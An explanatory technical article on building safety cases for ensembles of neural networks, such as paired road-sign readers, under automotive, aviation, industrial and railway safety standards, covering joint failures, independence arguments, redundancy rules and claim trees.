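# Safety cases for neural network ensembles under domain safety standards

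## Neural network ensembles and safety cases

A neural network ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that perform the same task, together with a combiner that merges their outputs into one. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Developers of cars, aircraft, trains and industrial machines use safety cases to persuade an assessor or a regulator.

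Engineers want to use neural networks for jobs such as reading road signs or finding a runway in a camera image, but a single network is hard to certify. One option is to add a second or third network, just as engineers have long installed redundant components in case one fails. Whether this helps depends on how trained networks differ from ordinary software and how they fail.

### Why a trained network is hard to certify

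A programmer who writes a sign reader by hand codes each rule explicitly (find a red ring, isolate the digits inside it, compare them with stored shapes). A neural network for the same job is a long chain of simple arithmetic, with no lines of code for these rules. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit the labels on a collection of example images. The developers influence what the network learns only indirectly, by choosing the images and the network's layout.

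DO-178C, the main software standard in aviation, was not written with neural networks in mind. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that the standard requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. The trace shows that all the code has a purpose and that the programmers forgot no requirement. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider this practically impossible for weights, because nobody can identify which ones implement a particular function. They also consider treating the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows developers to keep in separate files. But the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a small table but, in their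 judgement, impossible for a large network.

A developer can also meet DO-178C's test coverage objective for a neural network and learn almost nothing about what the tests have missed. Under the standard, developers measure how much of the source code their tests have exercised, from individual statements up to the separate conditions inside each branch. These measures suit programs with many branches, where a test may never enter the branch with the bug. Network code has hardly any branches, and every image passes through the same arithmetic. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks tested, one randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% code coverage. The same experiment activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.

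Researchers have proposed several replacements. Pei and colleagues counted activated neurons instead of executed lines, and used the count to guide a search that found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one, a driving network steered correctly on an image of a road but turned into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. They concede that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) suggests tracing neurons to recognisable features instead of tracing code to specifications. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) links requirements to the training data, and reprints a reviewer's objection that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection seems right, because a network may misread a new snowy sign even when the requirement to read signs in snow is linked to a folder of snowy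 images.

Regulators have also shifted their focus from code to data. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which is planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network handles inputs that were not in its training data. EASA (2026) gives the reason that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. Binding rules are still to come. The agency published proposed specifications in November 2025, and in September 2026 Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, still described it as moving toward domain-specific requirements.

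How much this matters depends on the integrity level, which is the degree of rigour a standard requires for a function. DO-178C uses levels A to E, where A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic and E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Cars have ASIL A to D and industrial systems have SIL 1 to 4, with D and 4 the strictest. Some standards allow redundancy to lower the level that each component must meet, under certain conditions. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network with frozen weights can satisfy every DO-178C objective at Level D, the second-lowest level. In their workflow, the network replaces the detailed "low-level" requirements, for which the standard sets no objectives at Level D. The standard does set objectives for them from Level C upwards, so the workflow can't avoid them at those levels.

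No complete certification method exists for the higher levels of criticality. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification approaches which concluded that none suffices at all levels. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and architectural constraints each cover only some of the objectives. An ensemble is an architectural measure. It does not make the individual networks less opaque, but is meant to make the system's safety depend less on understanding them.

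### Two networks and one road sign

An ensemble might contain two networks that read the same speed-limit sign from the same camera image. Their developers trained them separately on different pictures, so they have learned slightly different rules. The sign shows 60. If both networks output 60, the combiner passes 60 on. If one outputs 60 and the other 80, at least one must be wrong. The combiner can't tell which from the mismatch alone, but it can withhold the reading so that the car falls back on something safer. Pei and colleagues use the same logic to find errors without manual labels. If one self-driving system turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong.

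If both networks output 80, the comparison reveals nothing and the car gets a wrong limit.

A joint failure occurs when two or more ensemble members are wrong on the same input. If they also give the same wrong answer, it is an identical wrong output. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that character recognition researchers drew this distinction in the late 1990s: the benefit of a second channel depends on whether the channels fail together and whether they then give the same wrong answer.

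A hypothetical example shows how much the joint failure rate depends on whether the networks' errors are independent. Suppose two networks each misread 100 signs in 10,000. If their errors are statistically independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 signs. If instead 40 of the 100 signs that each network misreads are the same, both fail on 40 signs in 10,000, and on 30 of those they give the same wrong answer.

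| Out of 10,000 signs | One network | Two networks, independent errors | Two networks, 40 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading passed on | 9,900 | 9,801 | 9,840 |
| No reading, outputs differ | 0 | at least 198 | 130 |
| Wrong reading passed on | 100 | at most 1 | 30 |

Even with the shared errors, the pair passes on fewer wrong readings than one network does. The reduction is a little over threefold, compared with the factor of 100 predicted by multiplying the networks' error rates. Shared errors also make the pair look better on availability, the share of inputs for which the system gives a usable output, because the pair withholds fewer readings when its members are wrong together more often. A developer who tracks only how often the networks agree could mistake this for an improvement.

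A third network allows a majority vote. If three members each err independently with probability p, at least two of them err with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 10,000 when p is 0.01. Unlike a pair, the system still gives an answer when a single member is wrong. Doran (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, accurately describes voting as the masking of failures. Voting keeps the outvoted error from affecting the car, but it also hides the error from the engineers unless someone logs it.

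A classifier usually produces a score for each possible label, and averaging combines these scores across members. If one member gives 80 a score of 0.55 and 60 a score of 0.45, and the other gives 80 only 0.10 and 60 a score of 0.90, the averages are 0.325 and 0.675. The ensemble then chooses 60, the correct label, because the member that was right was also more confident. For outputs that are quantities, such as a distance, a standard formula gives the variance of the average's error. If n members have errors with mean zero and the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Adding members shrinks only the second term, so at a correlation of one half, even an unlimited number of members would leave half the variance of a single one.

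### What a second component protects against

Redundancy means having more than one component for a task, whether or not the components differ. Diversity means that the components differ in ways intended to stop them from failing together. Which of the two a system needs depends on the kind of failure.

Random hardware faults are physical accidents, such as a flipped memory cell or a loose connector. They tend to affect one unit at a time, so an identical copy on separate hardware is a good defence. Doran describes the equivalent for networks, two identical classifiers trained on the same data, as a way to make sure that a calculation ran correctly. It does not protect against a network that calculates correctly but has learned the wrong thing.

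A design fault is a human mistake built into a system, so every copy contains it. Bloomfield and colleagues found one while testing a self-driving golf cart. After a single brake command, the cart had to stop completely before it would accelerate again, even if its target speed had increased in the meantime. They traced this to the specification, so a second copy of the software would have braked the same way. They also mention the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems of the same design as the primary ones failed in the same way. Protecting against design faults requires diversity. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes two forms of it. Components can take different kinds of input, or different teams can build them with different models and training data.

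The golf cart tests also gave an example of a performance limitation, where a component works as designed but gives a wrong result. The testers put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, and in many runs the image-recognition network labelled the whole panel a bed. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that this was probably because the network had learned from pictures with a different context, while the printed car was surrounded by a lot of blank white space. They listed performance limitations separately from failures and misuse when they drew up their test scenarios.

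Unsuitable training data is sometimes a design fault that developers can fix by collecting better data, but no redesign can remove all of a network's error. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) divides that error into parts, one of which, the Bayes error, is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the problem. It is above zero wherever the correct label is uncertain, for instance because people label the same image differently. A sign half covered in snow may well be such an image, and it is just as ambiguous for every member of the ensemble.

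Neural networks in an ensemble are less likely to fail independently than separate hardware parts, such as connectors in different boxes. Two networks that look at the same snow-covered sign have an obvious reason to misread it together. Zhao and colleagues point out that in two-channel systems generally, a "hard" demand is likely to defeat both channels. A common cause is anything the members share that can make them fail together, such as a camera, a set of labels, or weights from the same earlier training. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers never assume independent failures and that they estimate the correlation from experimental data where possible.

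### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case makes such assumptions visible. It starts with its conclusion, a claim about the system, and breaks that claim into narrower ones until evidence, such as a test report, supports each of them.

Zhao and colleagues name Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) as the most popular notations for drawing a safety argument. In GSN, which ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that breaks it down is a "strategy", and a reference to evidence is a "solution". Other boxes give the context in which a claim applies. CAE calls much the same elements claims, arguments and evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use CAE for systems with learned components in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.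 The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes the claim tree, a simpler notation related to GSN.

For the two sign readers, a case with only three boxes could go like this (a real one branches much further):

- Claim: on motorways in daylight, the sign reader passes on a wrong speed limit at most once in 10,000 signs.
- Argument: two different networks read every sign, and the combiner withholds the reading when they differ, so only identical wrong outputs get through.
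- Evidence: a report that counts the identical wrong outputs on a large sample of signs from such motorways.

Suppose the evidence is instead two reports, one for each network, each showing an error rate of one in a hundred. The diagram looks as good as before, but the step from the reports to the claim now depends on another claim, that the two networks' errors are independent, which nobody has supported. Adelard, which makes software for drawing safety cases, notes that a GSN author may leave out the strategy box when the reasoning is straightforward. Leaving it out is a poor choice for an ensemble, because the reasoning that joins the members is the part most likely to be wrong.

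The words "on motorways in daylight" matter as much as the number because they state the operating domain, the conditions in which the system may be used. EASA's concept paper sets out an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the learned part, because the conditions determine which data the developers must collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a table format for recording both, on the grounds that developers have had no further guidance on this.

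The mathematics shows why the domain belongs inside the claim. Zhao and colleagues measure a classifier by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it gets a randomly arriving input wrong:

pfd = Σ 1[network's label for x ≠ true label of x] × P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x, the bracket is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and P(x) is the probability of meeting that input in operation. If the same network is moved from dry motorways to snowy mountain roads, P(x) changes, and so does the failure probability, even though the network's weights stay the same. Dong and colleagues also distinguish reliability claims, which concern all failures, from safety claims, which concern only failures that matter for safety. A single figure can easily obscure this difference. Misreading a speed limit of 80 as 60 may delay the driver a little, while misreading 30 as 80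 could kill someone.

In one of their examples, Zhao and colleagues associate SIL 4, the strictest industrial level, with a failure probability of at most one in 10,000 demands. A network that misreads one sign in a hundred misses that target by a factor of 100. If the errors of two such networks were independent, both would be wrong on the same sign once in 10,000 signs, and together they would appear to meet the target. With the 40 shared errors in the table, they are both wrong 40 times as often. A safety case therefore has to establish when two or three imperfect networks can together support a safety claim that none of them could support alone.

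## What the safety standards allow redundancy to prove

The main safety standards have for years each had a rule for conventional components that lets two redundant parts, both built to a modest integrity level, together serve a function that needs a higher one. These rules always require some form of independence between the parts.

With ordinary software, the rules for combining parts save money because a lower level requires fewer reviews, tests and documents. The rules matter more for neural networks. If a single network can reach only DO-178C's Level D, as Dmitriev and colleagues argue, combining parts may be the easiest way to use networks for anything more critical.

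### Cars

ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. A developer rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well the people involved could avoid that harm. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), or QM (quality management) where ordinary good practice is enough. The developer then writes a safety requirement, such as "the car shall not act on a wrong speed limit", and assigns the ASIL to it.

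Decomposition replaces a safety requirement with two redundant ones, each assigned to a separate part of the design. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) permits three splits for an ASIL D requirement: C with A, B with B, or D with QM. An ASIL C requirement can become B with A, and an ASIL B requirement can become A with A. Developers keep the original level in brackets, so splitting an ASIL D requirement into B with B produces two ASIL B(D) requirements.

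*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It names two important prerequisites for ASIL decomposition: the parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must comply with the original requirement by itself. If the parts are not sufficiently independent, both inherit the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, and the developer gains nothing from the decomposition.

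ASIL decomposition reduces only the effort required to avoid design faults in each part. The targets for random hardware failures stay the same, and the developer still has to integrate and test the combined parts at the original ASIL. Identical copies of the same software generally don't qualify for decomposition.

Developers support the claim of independence with a dependent failure analysis. They look for common cause failures, where one event disables both parts (a shared power supply fails), and for cascading failures, where a fault in one part spreads to the other (a faulty program overwrites the other part's memory). An annex to Part 9 lists kinds of coupling to check, including shared information inputs, components of identical type, and systematic coupling, such as through common tools. Developers have to rule out each coupling or add a measure that controls it.

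For the two networks that read speed-limit signs, this search immediately finds a shared camera, and probably a shared labelling team and training program. An analyst can document these, but the standard sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" independence, so an assessor can't look up whether the 40 shared errors in the earlier example would be acceptable.

### Aircraft

In aviation, the rule on redundancy is in ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft and their systems that applies one level above the software standard. The engineering society SAE published its latest revision in December 2023. Engineers first work out the worst effect a function's failure could have. A catastrophic effect calls for Level A, a hazardous one for Level B and a major one for Level C. The engineers then list the parts whose errors would have to coincide to cause that effect.

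A part that can cause the effect alone must be developed at the full level for that effect. If two independent parts would have to fail together to cause it, engineers can develop both one level lower: at B for a catastrophic effect, C for a hazardous one, and D for a major one. They can also keep one part at the full level and lower the others by more than one level, though not below C if the effect is catastrophic.

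ARP4754 distinguishes independence of requirements from independence of design. Requirements are independent when the parts perform different functions, so that one mistaken requirement can't affect both. Designs are independent when engineers develop the parts differently enough to make a shared design error unlikely. If only the designs are independent, engineers can lower the assurance level for the software and hardware but must still develop the requirements with full rigour.

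Two networks that read the same speed-limit sign have the same requirement, so a safety case can claim at most independence of design for them, even if their architectures and training data differ. A map that stores the speed limit for each road comes closer to independence of requirements, because a mistake in specifying what signs look like doesn't affect it.

Once engineers have assigned the levels, DO-178C governs each piece of software. It offers little credit for writing the same program in several dissimilar versions, because the protection they add is usually impossible to measure. Developers may still use them as extra protection on top of normal verification. Credit for an ensemble therefore has to come from ARP4754, at the system level.

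That rule would allow two Level D networks to support a function whose failure has a major effect, and a published case about runway signs uses it this way. EASA was more cautious in its 2024 concept paper. It advised against any reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent, its term for the part of a system that contains the learned model. It also expected to restrict learned items at Levels A and B until it had more experience with them. Two networks inside one constituent would get no reduction under this advice, but it is less clear whether a developer could avoid this limit by putting them in separate constituents.

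### Industrial systems

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO describes ISO 26262 as its adaptation for road vehicles. IEC 61508 grades components from 1 to 4 by systematic capability, which expresses how well the development process has guarded against design faults. Two components with the same capability can together count as one grade higher if they are sufficiently independent and a design fault in one can't defeat the safety function alone. The developer must justify the independence with an analysis of common cause failures. The developer can claim this increase only once, so four grade 1 components can't be combined to reach grade 3.

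This is much less credit than multiplying failure probabilities would give. For functions that act on demand, IEC 61508 assigns each SIL a tenfold band of failure probability, and SIL 2 runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If failures were independent, two components that each had a failure probability of one in 100 would together reach SIL 4, as in the earlier calculation for the sign readers, but the rule stops at SIL 3. The comparison is loose because systematic capability grades a process and is not a probability, but it suggests that the committee expected separately designed parts to share some faults.

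For neural networks, even a one-level increase can overstate the benefit of redundancy. The two sign readers with 40 shared errors both fail on 40 signs in 10,000, or one in 250, which is still in the SIL 2 band where each network started. A pair of networks could therefore meet the rule's formal requirements, including a common cause analysis, without improving by a single level.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence in its tables of software techniques as a way to correct faults during operation, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. This use has little to do with a network that reads images. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) point out in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that neither IEC 61508 nor the railway standard EN 50126 addresses how to develop or assure a machine learning model.

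Machine builders also have less practice in writing the arguments that would fill this gap. Safety cases are rare in machinery, and neither IEC 61508 nor the machinery standard ISO 13849 considers them, according to *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025). A developer who wanted to use two networks in a camera system that monitors the danger zone around a circular saw, for example, would find a rule for combining components but no established way to argue that the networks satisfy it.

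### Trains

EN 50126 sets out how railway engineers derive safety targets for a whole system and divide them among its functions. If a hazard arises only when two functions fail together, each can have a less demanding target than the system, provided the engineers show the functions are independent. EN 50129, a companion standard for signalling electronics, describes a design principle called composite fail-safety, in which at least two independent units perform the function and must agree before the system permits anything less restrictive than stopping. The system must also detect a dangerous fault in one unit before a second unit can fail in the same way.

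This is close to the combiner that withholds a sign reading when two networks differ, except in the detection requirement. A unit with a broken circuit tends to stay broken, so regular comparisons reveal the fault. A network that misreads one unusual object may be right on the next thousand images, and if the other network misreads the same object, comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error.

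Railway software has its own standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. While working on an obstacle detector for a driverless regional train, Zeller and Schnitzer found that the standard's Annex C describes the difficulties of AI only in abstract terms. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) likewise finds no guidance on when developers may use AI, how they should implement it or how an assessor should certify it.

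Thomas and Conrad suggest that a developer could meanwhile take measures such as dividing the operating domain into very small pieces, each with its own requirements, training images and tests, and checking the data for bias and gaps. They judge that such work might bring a learned component to "basic integrity", the railway grade below SIL 1, or perhaps to an initial SIL. Most safety-critical uses need more, so the architecture has to provide the rest. Their list of suitable architectural measures includes running dissimilar learned components in parallel and voting on or merging the results, but they give no figure for how much integrity this adds.

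The size of the difference is disputed. Thomas and Conrad report one analysis that puts selected automated driving functions at SIL 1 to SIL 3, while Zeller and Schnitzer's project, safe.trAIn, settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand. Some engineers would use the human driver as the benchmark, which is a demanding target if drivers make one error in 1,000 hours, as is commonly assumed. Recent studies, however, found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. Two networks might easily meet one of these targets but fall far short of another.

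### Rules for mistakes, applied to learned behaviour

These rules assume that a wrong output comes from a design fault that a review or test could have caught. Werling and colleagues note that no broadly accepted method exists for measuring software reliability statistically, so the standards rely on the rigour of the development process instead. More rigour should leave fewer mistakes, and two parts from separate processes should rarely contain the same mistake, so it is reasonable to accept somewhat less rigour for each.

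A network can misread a snow-covered sign even when every engineer followed the development process. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always find violations. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they identify, but they can't do that for this requirement.

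ISO 26262 explicitly excludes from its scope a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it works when nothing is broken. A network that computes exactly what its weights prescribe and still misreads a road sign has arguably not malfunctioned in the standard's sense. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares nine standards and similar documents against five known limitations of networks, such as poor generalisation to new conditions and lack of robustness, and marks none of the five as covered by ISO 26262.

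BMW's engineers ran into a more specific obstacle, which Werling and colleagues illustrate with simplified numbers. A stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the car ahead swerves around it. This happens once in 50 hours of driving. Without a reaction the car certainly hits the obstacle, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury. If the developer accepts one such injury in a billion hours, the system may fail to react with probability

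p = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or once in two million encounters. The same hazard comes out at ASIL B under ISO 26262's own tables.

No single sensor could plausibly achieve this, so the design has three channels, based on camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar, each with its own neural network. The car brakes if at least two channels request it. A software fault in one channel has no effect on the brakes, and for ordinary software this would justify a lower ASIL for each channel. But the rule requires each channel to meet the original requirement by itself, and each sometimes misses the obstacle, so all three stay at ASIL B.

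The standard lowers the level only if one channel is good enough on its own, but the developer needs three channels because that condition isn't met. Werling and colleagues think that a numerical analysis of how software faults and perception errors interact could resolve this conflict. The industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind the analysis, for example in a revised standard.

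### Standards for performance limits and AI

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out, where a system causes danger while working as designed. This subject is called the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Developers look for conditions that trigger a weakness, such as low sun in the camera. They then improve the function and repeat the process, and they continue to monitor the function after release.

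Werling and colleagues argue that redundant channels help against performance limits as well as faults, and they cite an annex of ISO 21448 in support. ISO 21448 does not use ASILs, so redundancy cannot lower one. To receive credit, an ensemble must instead reduce the rate of dangerous outputs. For highly automated cars, the standard suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to do so.

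An early attempt to connect the two approaches was a paper that SAE first listed as *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019). It extends dependent failure analysis to the technological shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers, so an analyst would check whether rain blinds both channels as well as whether a power cut disables them. This broader analysis is clearly more useful for an ensemble.

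ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both car standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less formality than a full standard. Zeller and Schnitzer describe its four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. Each phase produces evidence for an assurance argument. Pavlitska and colleagues list redundancy among the measures the specification recommends, along with robustness testing and data augmentation. Thomas and Conrad call its advice on architectures generic.

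ISO/PAS 8800 gives no rule for building an ASIL D function from two ASIL B networks. According to Werling and colleagues, its methods do not vary with the integrity level. It also assumes that the developer has already derived performance targets for the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but those standards don't provide such targets for highly automated cars. Zeller and Schnitzer add that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies no AI safety requirements that a system must fulfil.

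Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing functional safety standards can apply to it. Its chapter on mitigation treats redundancy, ensembles and diversity as one group of architectural measures. Because it is a technical report, it gives developers guidance but no requirements, so an assessor can't certify a product against it.

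### Whether two networks can be sufficiently independent

Neither ISO 26262 nor IEC 61508 defines sufficient independence in a way that settles whether trained networks meet it, and engineers can read the condition in two ways.

On the favourable reading, two differently built networks can qualify as "sufficiently" independent, which is all the standards demand. Conventional redundant software has never been completely independent either, since its programmers attended similar universities and worked from similar specifications. A developer can separate two networks at least as thoroughly. In BMW's example, the three channels use different sensors and learn from independently collected datasets, and the developers analyse the training tools for errors that could affect more than one channel. These measures seem to cover everything a traditional dependent failure analysis would require.

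In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) take this reading further by proposing a single large model with a separate branch, called an encoder, for each type of sensor. The model merges the encoders' outputs into a common internal representation, from which it produces its own outputs. Kirchner and colleagues argue that the independence of the encoders parallels ISO 26262's demand for freedom from common cause failures, and compare the merging step to a vote.

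The comparison is weak because everything after the merge is shared, so one error there affects the output whichever branch was right. Even the branches meet early in the implementation the paper describes, which projects the lidar data onto the camera image and processes the fused result with one network. The paper presents a concept without test results and leaves the verification of independence to future work.

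On the unfavourable reading, networks can't be sufficiently independent while they share a task, a data source or a sensor. Werling and colleagues provide some of the best support for this reading, although they rely on redundancy themselves. Radar and lidar work on different physical principles, yet both can have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background, so both may miss the same parked car. The situation on the road is itself a common cause of failure. Using different sensors reduces such common-cause effects but doesn't eliminate them.

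Two networks behind one camera have all of these problems and several more. Glare affects both, and if the labelling team consistently marked a 30 with a faded edge as an 80, both learn to misread it. Zeller and Schnitzer's project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real images, or with unreliability in rare "corner cases". Adding a second network trained on the same synthetic images would not narrow that gap, and it would help with corner cases only if the two networks failed on different ones.

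Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of failure. The favourable reading is sound for faults in code, tools and hardware, because two networks built by different teams and run on different processors can be as independent as any pair of conventional programs. For errors that the networks have learned, differences in how developers built them are poor evidence of independence, because the same image may be difficult for both. If the networks share a camera, the unfavourable reading is much stronger. If they use different sensors and separate data, the answer depends on how often they actually fail together.

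BMW's engineers model the dependence statistically rather than settling the question with a yes or no. They estimate how each channel performs in a given scenario and let shared influences, such as the car's speed, affect all channels at once. This produces an estimate of risk that a developer can compare with an acceptable figure, but it doesn't yet justify a lower ASIL. A dependent failure analysis for an ensemble would be far more convincing if it included a measured joint failure rate along with the usual list of shared causes.

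### The state of the revisions

Committees are revising several of these documents, but none of the revisions has resolved the issue so far. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the testing and certification company UL, predicted a release in 2027 at the earliest and listed artificial intelligence among the topics. Comments on the second working draft of Part 9, which contains the decomposition rule, closed on 3 March 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* is further along, and its draft has a voting start date of 14 October 2026. ISO's scope for the new Part 9 still excludes nominal performance, so the obstacle that BMW's engineers met may well remain after the revision.

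Wolny and colleagues report that the group that maintains IEC 61508 is also behind TR 5469 and its successor, TS 22440. TS 22440 is a technical specification and will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, includes architectures in the scope and says the document is for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British body, lists specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its experts were preparing a third edition in 2025.

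The EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Wolny and colleagues explain that, under the regulation, an AI-based person detector may need assessment by an outside body if no harmonised standard covers the product. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law. Until such a standard exists, the assessor has to decide case by case whether two networks are independent enough.

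SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint aviation standard for learned systems, ARP6983/ED-324. They planned to publish it at the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found it still unreleased in January 2025. EASA's specifications are still proposals. Thomas and Conrad expect the railway sector to adapt methods from cars and aircraft over the coming years.

| Domain | How redundancy can lower the level | Independence condition | What the documents contain on neural networks | Status |
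|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262: one ASIL D requirement becomes two at ASIL B(D), or C with A, or D with QM | Sufficient independence, shown by dependent failure analysis; each part also meets the original requirement alone | ISO 26262: nothing specific. ISO 21448: perception limits. ISO/PAS 8800: redundancy as one recommended measure, with no reduction in level | ISO 26262 from 2018, third edition in draft; ISO 21448 from 2022; ISO/PAS 8800 from December 2024 |
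| Aircraft | ARP4754: two parts one level below the function, or one at full level with others lower | Independence of requirements, of design, or both; each affects what engineers can lower | DO-178C: nothing specific. EASA's 2024 concept paper: no reduction inside a machine-learning constituent | ARP4754 revised in December 2023; ARP6983/ED-324 unreleased in January 2025; EASA specifications proposed in November 2025 |
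| Industry | IEC 61508: two components count as one grade higher, once only | Sufficient independence, justified by common cause analysis | IEC 61508: nothing on learned models. TR 5469: ensembles as an option, without requirements | IEC 61508 from 2010; TR 5469 from January 2024; TS 22440 Part 3 in committee draft in April 2026 |
| Trains | EN 50126: less demanding targets for functions that must fail together to cause a hazard | Demonstrated independence of the functions | EN 50716, Annex C: an abstract description of the difficulties | EN 50716 from 2023, with no specific guidance on certifying AI |

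## The structure of the argument, from top claim to evidence

None of these standards explains how to argue that two networks are independent enough, so developers have to work that out in the safety case. The argument they need depends on what the second network is for.

### Three uses of an ensemble

In the most modest use of an ensemble, the developer claims only that the combined output, whether an average of the members' scores or a vote, is right more often than a single network's output would be. To support this claim, the developer can test the ensemble as a single component. Errors that the members share already count against the ensemble in the test result, so the safety case needs no separate claim that the members' errors are independent.

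A second network can also serve as a failure detector, with a combiner that withholds the reading when the two outputs differ. The evidence for this use is the share of errors that the comparison catches, which Burton (2022) calls the diagnostic coverage in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. In the earlier example with shared errors, the comparison catches 70 of the first network's 100 errors in 10,000 signs, a coverage of 70%. With independent errors, coverage would be at least 99%. The combiner also raises false alarms, withholding readings for 60 signs that the first network read correctly. Calculating these figures requires a record of each member's output on every sign, so a test of average accuracy is not enough.

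The third use is to develop each member at a lower integrity level than the function requires. Besides a good test result, the developer needs to show that the members are independent and, under ISO 26262, that each meets the original requirement on its own.

A safety case can easily support one use of an ensemble with evidence for another. Suppose that a vote among five networks halves the error rate of a single network. This improves average performance, but the errors that remain after a vote tend to be the ones that most members share, so disagreement between the members might give little warning of them.

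### A claim tree for two sign readers

The following tree is for the two networks that read speed-limit signs, with the second network used as a failure detector. A developer who also wants a lower integrity level would need stronger evidence for claims 2 and 5.

- Top claim: the ensemble meets the safety requirement allocated to it, which is to pass on a wrong speed limit at most once in 10,000 signs on motorways in daylight.
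  - Claim 1: the requirement and the operating domain are right.
    - Evidence: the car's hazard analysis, expert review and simulation.
    - Step from evidence to claim: judgement.
  - Claim 2: each network meets its own requirement.
    - Evidence: checks on the data, tests on images the developers have never seen, and robustness tests.
    - Step: statistical inference, plus a judgement that the test images resemble real ones.
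  - Claim 3: the networks rarely fail jointly.
    - Evidence: a count of joint failures and identical wrong outputs, with both networks tested on the same signs.
    - Step: statistical inference from very few failures, plus the same judgement about the images.
  - Claim 4: the combiner is correct and handles disagreement safely.
    - Evidence: conventional software verification, and an analysis of what the car does without a reading.
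    - Step: deductive for the comparison, judgement for the car's response.
  - Claim 5: no shared input, data, tool or hardware defeats the diversity.
    - Evidence: a dependent failure analysis, and tests that disturb each shared item.
    - Step: judgement that the list of shared items is complete.
  - Claim 6: claims 1 to 5 stay true in operation and after retraining.
    - Evidence: monitoring, labelled samples from the road, and repeated tests after each change.
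    - Step: judgement about future conditions.

The step from the six claims up to the top claim is close to deductive. Only identical wrong outputs get past the combiner, so:

P(wrong reading passed on) = P(both networks give the same wrong reading) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

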